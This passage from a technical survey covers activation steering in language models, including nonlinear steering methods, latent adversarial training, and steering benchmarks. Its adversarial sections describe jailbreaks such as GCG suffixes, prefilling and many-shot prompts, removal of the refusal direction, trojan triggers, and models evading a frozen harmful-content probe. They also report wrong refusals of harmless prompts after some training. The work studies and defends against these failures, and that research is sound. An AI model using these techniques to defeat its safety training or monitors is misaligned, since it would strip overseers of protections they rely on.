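### Worked example 3: a curved boundary

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model shows the target behaviour when

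F(h) = 1 − h₁² − 4h₂²

is positive. The boundary F = 0 is an ellipse around the origin, 2 units wide and 1 unit high. Two prompts start outside it, at (3, 1) and (−3, 1).

No fixed vector can move both points inside the ellipse, because adding the same vector to both leaves them 6 units apart and the ellipse is only 2 units wide.

The gradient of F is (−2h₁, −8h₂), so it points left from the first prompt and right from the second. But a single step of any length is not enough. For example, the gradient at (3, 1) is (−6, −8). Along that direction, F is highest at about (1.97, −0.37), where it is still −3.4.

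With many small steps, the direction can turn. A step of 0.1 times the gradient multiplies h₁ by 0.8 and h₂ by 0.2:

| Steps | h | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | −12 |
| 1 | (2.4, 0.2) | −4.9 |
| 2 | (1.92, 0.04) | −2.7 |
| 3 | (1.54, 0.01) | −1.4 |
| 4 | (1.23, 0.00) | −0.5 |
| 5 | (0.98, 0.00) | +0.03 |

The first step mostly corrects the second coordinate, and the later steps move almost straight left. The path for the other prompt is the mirror image of this one and also ends inside.

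Steps of 0.3 times the gradient are too large, because each one multiplies h₂ by −1.4 and the activation swings back and forth, further from the ellipse each time. Oozeer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with K-Steering, where extra steps helped when α was small but quickly made the text incoherent when α was large.

The example assumes that F describes the behaviour exactly. But a classifier learns F from labelled activations, and following the gradient of F for many steps can produce activations unlike any in the training data.

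### Quadratic probes

The score F in the example is a quadratic probe, the kind that Zhu and Khalili use in WAQS. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, with averages μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the best such probe has the gradient

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

The first term pulls h towards the centre of the positive class, and the second pushes it away from the centre of the negative class. If the covariances are equal, h cancels out, leaving Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the Fisher discriminant of worked example 1. Under this model, the direction needs to depend on the input only if the two classes have different covariances.

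WAQS takes a single step, h′ = h + α(2Wh + w), which is a matrix times h plus a constant. If h is the output Az + c of a linear layer, replacing A with (I + 2αW)A and c with (I + 2αW)c + αw merges the edit into that layer. The steered model then runs as fast as the original. Zhu and Khalili prove that this works only for scores of degree two or less, because the gradient of any other smooth score is not a matrix times h plus a constant.

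Merging makes the edit a permanent change to the weights, so the user can no longer adjust its strength from prompt to prompt. Merging also doesn't work for edits to the residual stream itself, because part of the stream passes from layer to layer without going through any weight matrix. These edits have to run at each token, although restricting W to low rank keeps the added computation small.

On TruthfulQA, Zhu and Khalili used a rank-1 probe to edit one attention head in Llama 2 7B. They compared this method with constant vectors and with spherical steering, which rotates the activation towards a target. A judge model rated the answers for truth and informativeness. MC1 measures how often the model gives the one correct option the highest probability, and cross-entropy measures its prediction error on ordinary text.

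| Method | Truthful × informative | MC1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.3% | 33.8% | 2.13 |
| Difference of means | 18.8% | 33.8% | 2.17 |
| Spherical steering | 19.3% | 34.0% | 2.54 |
| Quadratic probe, frozen direction | 13.5% | 33.7% | not reported |
| Quadratic probe | 20.4% | 35.4% | 2.41 |

The frozen version is a good control because it uses the same trained probe but always applies the gradient at the average training activation. Since the gradient is linear in h plus a constant, this fixed direction equals the average of the individual directions. Freezing removed the entire advantage over the linear probe, so the gain came from adapting to the input rather than from finding a better average direction.

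The advantage over the difference of means is much smaller, at 1.6 points, and came with a cross-entropy 0.24 higher, which corresponds to a perplexity about 27% higher. Zhu and Khalili describe the methods' fluency as comparable and report nearly identical KL divergences of 0.005 and 0.006, which are hard to reconcile with the difference in cross-entropy. They also chose each method's strength by its MC1 score, so the comparison of free-text answers may not show any method at its best.

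The result was clearer on Gemma 3 12B, where the quadratic probe scored 20.7% and the difference of means scored 16.4%. The quadratic probe also had slightly lower cross-entropy and less than a quarter of the KL divergence. For sycophancy in multiple-choice questions, subtracting the quadratic direction had about twice the effect of subtracting the contrastive vector (0.078 against 0.040), but for corrigibility the methods were nearly equal. On refusal, quadratic steering did about as well as constant vectors or slightly better, with similar scores on general-knowledge tests.

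### Taking many steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, treat steering as movement along a path. The activation at time t moves in the direction of the gradient,

dh/dt = ∇F(h)/|∇F(h)|

and the total time T sets the steering strength. Ordinary activation addition covers the whole distance in one step, while ODESteer takes ten steps and recomputes the direction before each.

F estimates log(p₊(h)/p₋(h)), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of positive and negative activations. If both classes are normal with identity covariance, the gradient of this log-ratio is exactly the difference of means. A linear probe estimates the same ratio by logistic regression. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) extends this account to spherical steering. ODESteer also uses logistic regression, but on 8,000 random features that approximate products of pairs of coordinates.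 It does not train the language model or use an additional neural network.

Zhao and colleagues prove that F increases along the path almost everywhere. The guarantee concerns the estimated score, so it does not imply that the behaviour improves. They tested the method on helpfulness, TruthfulQA and toxic prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Preferred to unedited reply | Truthful × informative | Toxicity score |
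|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.0% | 45.0% | 0.226 |
| Linear probe | 51.0% | 54.4% | 0.185 |
| Difference of means | 53.8% | 51.7% | 0.203 |
| ODESteer, one step | 56.6% | 62.1% | 0.123 |
| ODESteer, ten steps | 58.2% | 63.2% | 0.116 |

Across three models, the one-step version kept at least 80% of the improvement over the linear probe on truthfulness and toxicity, and 53–78% on helpfulness. Most of the benefit therefore came from the nonlinear score. The turning path added comparatively little, although it mattered a lot in worked example 3. This is also convenient for methods such as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which follows the gradient of a score based on similarity to the training activations and usually takes only one step to save computation.

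ODESteer's gains over the linear methods are large, but the methods were not compared at equal side effects. On the toxicity test, perplexity was 19.1 without steering, 18.6 with the difference of means and 20.9 with ODESteer. On TruthfulQA, 97.4% of answers were informative without steering, 97.2% with the difference of means and 94.4% with ODESteer. Zhao and colleagues describe a search over strengths for the linear probe but not for the difference of means, so a stronger vector might have narrowed the gap. However, they chose the layer by how well the difference of means worked there, which favoured that baseline. In Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 65.9% on truthfulness without steering, ODESteer beat the difference of means by only 2.7 points.

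### Changing the coordinates

Another way to make the edit depend on the input is to add a fixed vector in different coordinates. If φ is a nonlinear map with an inverse, the edit is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αu)

The vector u is constant, but the resulting change in h depends on h. For small α, the change is approximately αJ⁻¹u, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at h. If φ is linear, J is the same everywhere, so the method is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to h.

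In *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, Nguyen and Le (2026) train a small invertible neural network as φ, so that the classes become easier to separate and to control with a straight-line shift. They call the method INNSteer and report that it gave better control than linear and nonlinear baselines across several model families, with little loss of fluency. The network must be trained beforehand, and each edit requires running it and then its inverse.

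*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA instead of a neural network. Ordinary PCA finds the straight directions along which data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after adding products of the coordinates, here up to degree two or three, as extra coordinates, so a straight line in the expanded space can be a curve in the original one. The method maps the activation into this space, moves it along the difference between the class averages, and maps it back approximately. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

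To justify a curved steering method, the researchers first measured how curved activation space is. They trained a set of autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they compared the length of the shortest path along the learned surface with the straight-line distance. The ratio of the two lengths often differed from 1 and varied between concepts, which they take as evidence against a linear geometry.

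A ratio other than 1 does not prove that the surface is curved, because the researchers' definition uses the path length in activation space but the straight-line distance in the compressed space. An autoencoder that multiplied every compressed vector by 5 would give a ratio of 5 even for a flat surface. A test on artificial data avoids this problem because the researchers set the curvature themselves. In that test, the two methods gave similar results at low curvature, but at high curvature linear steering pushed points far from the data.

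The next table compares Curveball with the difference of means on language models. The first four rows give the change in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the last four give the change in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
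| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, but won only three of the eight free-text tests and tied one. The linear results for Phi are suspicious because linear vectors changed its humour and excitement scores by 85 points or more but barely changed its multiple-choice answers. This suggests a poor choice of strength or layer for those questions, especially since the table reports the largest effect among the strengths tried and the two methods measure strength in different units. The comparison also includes no measure of lost fluency or knowledge.

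Raval and colleagues suggest a way to predict when Curveball will help. For each concept, they correlated the size of Curveball's edit with the distance between an activation and its paired example from the other class. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three concepts on which Curveball clearly won in Llama. It was negative for corrigibility and at most 0.14 for the four traits. Linear steering won on four of these last five concepts. The pattern is promising, but it comes from eight concepts and the researchers noticed it after seeing the results.

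Kernel PCA normally compares each new activation with every stored training activation, and Curveball's datasets contain 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per behaviour. The researchers expect slower generation but don't measure it.

### A nonlinear map trained on its effects

INNSteer and Curveball derive their coordinates from activations. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) instead trains an invertible network φ through the language model. The procedure resembles distributed alignment search. It takes a prompt without the feature, replaces one coordinate of φ(h) with the value from a prompt that has the feature, and then runs the later layers.

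For behaviours that no single token reveals, Kim computes the training loss from the model's internal activations. At many later layers and positions, the loss compares the activation's projection onto the local difference of means with the average projection for prompts that have the feature. A position stops adding to the loss once its projection reaches that average, so training has to shift activations at many positions rather than push one to an extreme. After training, the coordinate is set to a stored average.

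Kim tested the method only on refusal. One small nonlinear edit did about as well as linear methods that edit many positions, and far better than a linear map trained with the same loss. The last comparison supports the view that nonlinearity itself can help, and Liu's experiment with a nonlinear map for medical reasoning didn't include one like it. The other linear methods edit every position by design, so Kim's experiment doesn't show how few edits they need. Kim also didn't measure side effects, which could be large even when the edit is small.

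Kim concludes that the method uncovers a nonlinear feature inside the model. The proof by Sutter and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a flexible invertible map trained on swaps can also produce a parasite feature. The method worked best in the middle layers and poorly in early ones, which shows that it cannot create an effective feature in every layer. It may still have produced a parasite feature in the layers where it works.

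### Flows

Flow-based steering learns the path itself. In the usual form of training, called flow matching, the researcher draws an activation h₀ from the starting class and h₁ from the target class, and chooses a random point between them,

h_t = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

A neural network learns to predict the velocity h₁ − h₀ from h_t and t. At run time, the method starts from the current activation and follows the predicted velocities for several steps. If the network could output only a constant vector, the best choice under squared error would be the difference of means. Any gain from a flow must therefore come from varying the velocity with the activation.

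*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces a flow-based method called FLAS, and *UniSteer* (2026) guides flow matching with a text description so that one model can serve several purposes. Both need to run a trained velocity network at each step, which takes more computation than adding a vector. To make its comparisons fairer, *UniSteer* gives all methods, including contrastive activation addition and ODESteer, the same mixture of training data.

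Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier flow-based method, TruthFlow, as one of their baselines. On truthfulness, it scored within a point of the difference-of-means method in three of four models and 3.6 points higher in Mistral 7B. But on the toxicity test, its perplexity was higher than that of difference of means in all four models, and about twice as high in Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Zhao and colleagues developed a competing method, so independent rankings of ODESteer and FLAS are a better guide to what the newer methods achieve.

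### Stronger linear baselines

Many of these papers compare their method with a linear probe, which is a weak baseline. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the difference of means did better than directions from classifiers or PCA on most tasks. In Zhu and Khalili's experiment with Llama 2, switching from the linear probe to the difference of means gained 5.5 points, and switching from there to the quadratic probe gained less than a third as much.

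Even a well-tuned difference of means tests only part of the claim, because it differs from the nonlinear methods in two ways: its direction is fixed and so is its strength. Contextual linear steering changes only the second of these:

h′ = h + α(h)v

The direction v stays the same, but the strength α(h) depends on the activation h. Capping is a simple example. Such a method can avoid steering too hard on one prompt and too weakly on another, and it doesn't need a curved boundary.

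The rank-1 version of WAQS is close to this. Its matrix has the form W = ½(pqᵀ + qpᵀ) for two learned vectors p and q, so the edit is

α[(q·h)p + (p·h)q + w]

The method adds three fixed vectors, two of them with strengths that depend on h. The frozen control shows that these strengths have to vary, but not that the direction has to change as well. Steering with the difference of means, using a fitted strength that depends on h, would test whether the direction has to change.

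The results from ODESteer suggest that making the edit depend on the input is not always enough to improve much on the difference of means. One of its baselines, MiMiC, fits a normal distribution to each class and moves activations from one to the other with a linear map, so its edit also varies with h. On TruthfulQA in Falcon, Mistral and Llama, MiMiC scored within 2.2 points of the difference of means, while one step of ODESteer scored 6 to 12 points above it. Unless those baselines were badly tuned, the nonlinear score captured something that a linear map did not.

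*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* finds that the change from one layer to the next is close to linear near any given activation. The best linear approximation can differ between prompts, so this finding does not justify using the same vector everywhere. It suggests that a simple linear calculation at each prompt could capture much of the benefit of a more complex nonlinear method. A decisive comparison would include this calculation, a difference-of-means vector whose strength depends on the context, and one step of a nonlinear method, all tuned to the same KL divergence on unrelated text.

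## Experiments with adversarial search and adversarial training

Following a classifier's gradient can lead to activations on which the classifier is wrong. Adversarial methods look for such failures. Some search for the smallest activation change that produces a chosen result, such as a harmful reply from a model that normally refuses. Others train two networks against each other, so that each adapts to changes in the other. The two main methods, latent adversarial training and adversarial representation engineering, both change the model's weights, and the finished model runs without steering. Latent adversarial training does steer the model toward misbehavior during training.

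### Projected gradient descent

Researchers usually fix a maximum length ε and use projected gradient descent to search for the most effective perturbation δ within it, rather than searching directly for the smallest change. As when training an optimised vector, each round adds δ to the activations, runs the later layers and moves δ a small step against the gradient of a loss. If δ is then longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/|δ|. For example, if ε = 6, the vector (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3.6, 4.8). In its version of latent adversarial training, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) set ε to 6 and used 16 rounds per search.

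The perturbation δ has far more freedom than an optimised steering vector because it is specific to one prompt and can differ at every token and layer. For a 50-token prompt and edits at four layers of Llama 3 8B, δ contains about 819,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector. A successful δ therefore shows that the model can still produce a behaviour, but not that one reusable direction controls it.

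### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training alternates between searching for a perturbation that makes the model fail and training the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted version, in which the perturbation δ only has to make the correct output less likely. They hoped to remove hidden faults such as trojans, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. It may be impossible to find the trigger by trying inputs, but perturbing the activations might produce the same behaviour without it.

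In image classification, latent perturbations gave better trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness than random perturbations or changes to the image. In text classification, they outperformed embedding perturbations by only about 1%. In some text-generation settings, adversarial training with either latent or embedding perturbations made a model respond more strongly to its trojan.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. For each harmful request, let r be a harmful reply and c a refusal. The search minimises

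L_attack = −log P(r | h + δ) − log(1 − P(c | h + δ)), with |δ| ≤ ε

which pushes the model towards the harmful reply and away from the refusal. Training then changes the weights to minimise the same loss with r and c swapped, while δ stays in place. A further term, computed without any perturbation, preserves the model's answers to harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's tokens, at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit at each.

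The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request, prefilling writes the start of the model's reply, and GCG adds a suffix found by gradient search. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG suffix.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
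| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal and adversarial training | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training reduced every attack's success, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 2.5 points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The last row combines latent perturbations with perturbations of the embeddings, so it doesn't show the effect of latent perturbations alone. In Llama 2 7B, perturbing only the embeddings cut the success rate of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and that of the many-shot attack from 20.8% to zero. Adding latent perturbations improved average robustness further, but there was little room left for improvement. The absolute rates also depend on the grader. With a second grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 59.6%, though the ranking of the training methods was similar.

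The evidence from trojans is stronger because the experiments compare the same training with and without latent perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful replies after a trigger phrase and fine-tuned them without showing them the trigger. One model's safety score on triggered prompts was −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and +2.7 after the same training with latent perturbations. The perturbations lowered its MMLU score by 0.8 points.

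They also tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Retraining repeatedly on only two relevant examples recovered, on average, 75% of the lost performance after standard unlearning and 60% after unlearning with latent perturbations. Much of the knowledge was evidently still there in both cases, though the perturbations made it somewhat harder to recover.

One experiment removed the promotion term from the dual objective, so the search pushed away from the refusal without aiming for a harmful reply. The trained model lost less general ability than one trained with both terms. It resisted most attacks about as well or slightly worse, but did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Aiming for a harmful reply therefore made the search more useful for training. The experiment does not show whether a suppression term improves a reusable steering vector, since it varied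 only the promotion term.

### Later versions of the defence

If every perturbation is optimised to produce a similar harmful reply, training may protect the model against only one kind of failure. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore search for many perturbations at once, without specifying a reply. They add each perturbation at an early layer and measure the average change it causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix of these changes, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm increases with both the size and the variety of the changes. For example, two perpendicular changes of length 1 give a norm of 2, while two identical ones give 1.41. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations.

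Chen and colleagues compared this with targeted perturbations and with ReFAT, a method that removes the refusal direction from the activations during training. ReFAT needs no gradient search, because it computes the direction as a difference of means. It is based on the finding in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) that jailbreak prompts tend to move activations against the refusal direction. The table shows scores for harmful compliance under a jailbreak that hides requests in code, and how often the models refused harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

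| Perturbation in training | Code jailbreak: Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Wrong refusals: Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.3 | 22.3 | 25.9 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted | 19.9 | 19.2 | 22.8 | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.9 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| Many, without a target | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

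Removing the refusal direction, a linear edit, worked about as well as the targeted gradient search. Across seven jailbreaks and three models, it gave the lower score in 15 of 21 comparisons, mostly by small margins, and it caused fewer wrong refusals in all three models. Gradient search did clearly better only when it produced a varied set of perturbations.

Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 perturbations protected Qwen as well as training on all 512, and better than training on a single targeted one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity matters more than number, but they did not test 64 similar perturbations, which would separate the two effects more clearly. Their training data also included 1,000 borderline prompts from the benchmark they used to measure wrong refusals. These were separate from the test prompts, but probably made the refusal rates look better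 than they would on unfamiliar prompts.

Training against perturbations does not necessarily protect a model from steering. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with untargeted perturbations. They then computed the model's refusal direction as a difference of means and removed it. The model refused only 16.9% of harmful requests after this attack, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a model trained on perturbed embeddings. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so the training may not have made the model more vulnerable to this attack, but it didn't make it more resistant.

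This may be because the training had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts into fewer directions. Two directions accounted for 74% of the variance in that difference, compared with 54% in the original model. The direction taken from the trained model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models.

Other recent studies aim to reduce the computation or the need for harmful examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation for both the search and the defence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements about personality, with perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) replaces the search with random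 perturbations during training, then blends the new weights with the original ones to preserve general ability.

### A classifier that changes with the model

Adversarial training can also make a classifier harder to exploit. Suppose a classifier scores anger as h₁ + 3h₂, where h₁ makes the text angry and h₂ only reflects a phrase that happened to be common in the angry examples. Raising the score by 3 takes a change of 3 in h₁ but only 1 in h₂. Training a model to raise this score will mostly change h₂, so the text will stay calm. Retraining the classifier on the new activations then forces it to rely on h₁, because h₂ no longer separates angry examples from calm ones.

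In *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (2024), Zhang, Wei and colleagues build this retraining into their method. They collect two sets of prompts, one with an added instruction such as "respond in an angry manner" and one without. In each round, they train a small neural network, called the discriminator, to distinguish the two sets by the language model's activations. They then freeze the discriminator and adjust LoRA weights added to the language model until the discriminator assigns activations from both sets to the target class. The rounds continue until a retrained discriminator can hardly distinguish the sets. The gradient passes through the activations, but the method permanently changes the model's weights.

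This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 30.4% to 52.1%, compared with 36.8% for the inference-time intervention of Li and colleagues. It raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 40.5% to 60.1%, compared with 45.2% for the intervention. When Llama 2 was edited to remove refusals, it refused 0.5% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% with a linear contrast vector. Repeated four-word sequences made up 7.5% of the edited model's text, compared with 22.9% with the contrast vector and 4.0% without any edit.

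The differences are large, but the method can change many weights, while the linear baselines make simple edits. The main comparisons also lack a version with a frozen discriminator, which would show how much the retraining contributes. The method worked less well as a defence. It raised Vicuna 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests with a GCG suffix from 3.5% to 32.3%. The paper's text gives an attack success rate of 28.8% here, but a refusal rate of 32.3% implies a success rate of 67.7%.

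*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides more direct evidence on retraining. In its experiments, models were trained to lower a probe's score for harmful content, and they evaded a frozen probe by shifting their representations. When the researchers updated or refitted the probe during training, its weight vector rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the original vector could end up almost unrelated to the one that worked. In one example, a model trained against an updated probe answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe. A newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the concept remained readable even though the reply was harmless.

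### Dreaming Vectors

Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can be exploited in the same way. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study, and inputs an activation by adding it to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder token. A researcher can then ask, for example, which animal the activation represents.

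*Dreaming Vectors*, a 2026 experiment with Gemma 2 9B, ran this process backwards. It fixed the question and the answer, then used gradient descent to find a vector v that would make the oracle give that answer. The loss was

max(0, −log P(answer) − 0.01) + 5(|v| − 1)²

The first term reaches zero once the oracle gives the answer a probability of about 99%, and the second keeps the length of v close to 1. The author then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it to Gemma's activations at layer 21.

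Many of these vectors steered the model. With a vector for birds, Gemma answered a request for five animals with five birds. Other vectors made it more sycophantic or made it respond as if the user were a man. The author roughly estimates that most of the examples worked about 40% of the time. Some vectors also carried unrelated content, since nothing in the loss excluded it. One search for a "male user" vector found one that made Gemma reply in Dutch. The vectors had almost no similarity to contrastive vectors for the same concepts, although the oracle recognised the concepts in both.

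A second search added a penalty on the average squared change in Gemma's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. For birds, this produced a vector that worked just as well on the oracle but changed the final layer by 1.5, compared with 52 for the first vector. When asked for five animals with the second vector added, Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, its text became repetitive but still contained no birds. These outputs are better evidence that the vector was inactive than the small change in the final layer, because a perfectly specific bird vector would also have no effect on neutral prompts.

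The oracle's reading therefore could not distinguish a vector that changed behaviour from one that did not. The author repeated the bird experiment three times with the same result but found no other concept for which it worked reliably. This counterexample shows that an oracle can be wrong in this way, but not how often. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that current oracles give vague or invented answers, and that better training improved their capabilities only slightly. Oracles can also make the opposite error. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

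### Rewording the prompt

Adversarial search can target a steered model's input instead of its activations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (2026), Le and Le kept each steering vector fixed and changed the test questions. Three attack programs replaced words with synonyms, altered characters or filled in masked words, while keeping the meaning similar. They searched for wordings that lowered the steered model's probability of giving the target answer, and stopped once that probability fell below 0.3.

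Directional robustness is the share of tested questions on which steering still raises the log-odds of the target answer. The largest drop was 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%, for a self-improvement vector found with PCA in Qwen3-14B. More complex methods did not consistently reduce the drop. For conscientiousness in the same model, it was 49 points for the difference of means, 46 for a probe-based method and 49 for ODESteer, whose direction depends on the input.

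These figures describe the worst wordings a search could find, not the effect of ordinary typos. The target answer's probability also fell to around 0.25 or below with every method, but the stopping rule largely guarantees this when an attack succeeds. Directional robustness is more informative because it compares the steered and unsteered models on the same altered question.

Some vectors had little effect even before any attack. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering changed the average probability of the target answer by at most 0.06 on the four main tasks. Directional robustness in this model was often exactly 50%, the score a vector would get by always pushing towards "Yes" if "Yes" were the target answer to half the questions.

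Le and Le also altered the text used to build the vectors. This shifted the layer that an automatic selection method recommended by up to 20 layers, averaged across the three attacks (the abstract gives a maximum of 17). Vectors built from the altered text, which they call adversarially trained, worked somewhat better on altered test questions with PCA or the difference of means on the larger models. The probe-based method gained less and ODESteer almost nothing. Most of the new vectors still worked on ordinary questions, but the selection method often missed their best layer.

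Instructions in the prompt can also work against steering. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) added requests to suppress a concept the model was being steered to mention. Trained steering vectors overrode these requests better than prompts asking for the concept did. This supports Meek and colleagues' suggestion, which they had not tested, that steering is harder to undo than a prompt. The most resistant vectors reduced general ability more, while vectors applied to only a few prompt tokens gave a better balance between resistance and ability.

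Someone with access to a model's activations can attack steering by subtracting the concept's direction from them. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested this attack on models that had learned to respond to steering during pretraining. It weakened steering in these models about as much as it weakened steering added after pretraining. The paper measured the strength of each attack relative to the length of the model's activation vectors, which differed more than 500-fold between models.

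### Length limits, ensembles and behavioural checks

Limiting an edit's length is the most common safeguard, but length can be a poor measure of how unusual the edit is. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of length 1 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the limit to account for such differences and found no clear benefit. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch. When Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the limit in an unlearning experiment, the model kept more general ability but forgot less. They also changed how they trained the weights, so the rescaling may not be the cause.

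Small edits can also be harmful. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looked for directions in which a small change to a steering vector sharply changes the behavioural loss. These directions made up only 1–5% of a contrastive vector's squared length, yet steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53–100% of cases. Removing them typically cut the vector's curvature to a quarter. Limiting an edit's length also does not keep activations within the set that prompts can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that random steering vectors almost always move activations out of this set, and that even a vector designed to imitate a natural activation diverges from it at the next token.

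An adversarial search against an ensemble must find an edit that fools several classifiers at once. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different subsets of the same data, found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weight vectors, and concluded that one edit is less likely to fool them all. But the protection may be modest. If every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.25, a step along the average of the ten weight vectors would raise each probe's score by 57% as much as a step of the same length aimed at that probe alone, so an edit less than twice as long could fool all ten.

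Behavioural checks do not need a classifier of activations, but their results depend on the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their adversarially trained Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with targeted perturbations, it refused 38.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

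## Benchmarks that compare steering methods

Papers that introduce a steering method usually differ in their tasks, baselines and steering strengths, so it is hard to rank methods across papers. Benchmarks test many methods on the same concepts, with the same training examples and the same judge. The best-known ones measure whether a method can make a model bring up a given topic.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and inserting it

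*AxBench* (2025) uses sets of 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2. A concept may be a topic, such as terms related to apple trees, or a rule, such as including a telephone number. The training data for each concept contain 72 responses that express it and 72 that do not. The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and a language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The final score is the harmonic mean,

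3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. A good answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does gibberish full of it.

The benchmark also tests detection, meaning how well a direction separates text with the concept from text without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 0.940 and the difference of means 0.942. When the same directions were used to steer the model, the probe scored 0.098 and the difference of means 0.239. Detection accuracy is therefore almost no help in predicting which of the two steers better. The higher steering score for the difference of means fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering directions lie close to it.

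SSV, a vector trained on output text, scored even lower than the probe, at 0.026. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, scored 0.543, and a prompt written by a language model scored 0.894. These scores are averages over two layers in each of two models.

The SSV result reflects how the vector was trained more than it reflects the use of output gradients. Wu and colleagues later trained the same kind of vector on the same concepts, using only the loss that promotes the concept. They varied the steering strength during training and searched 72 combinations of settings for each method. The table shows their results alongside some of the original ones.

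| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| RePS vector | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Promotion-only vector, retuned | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
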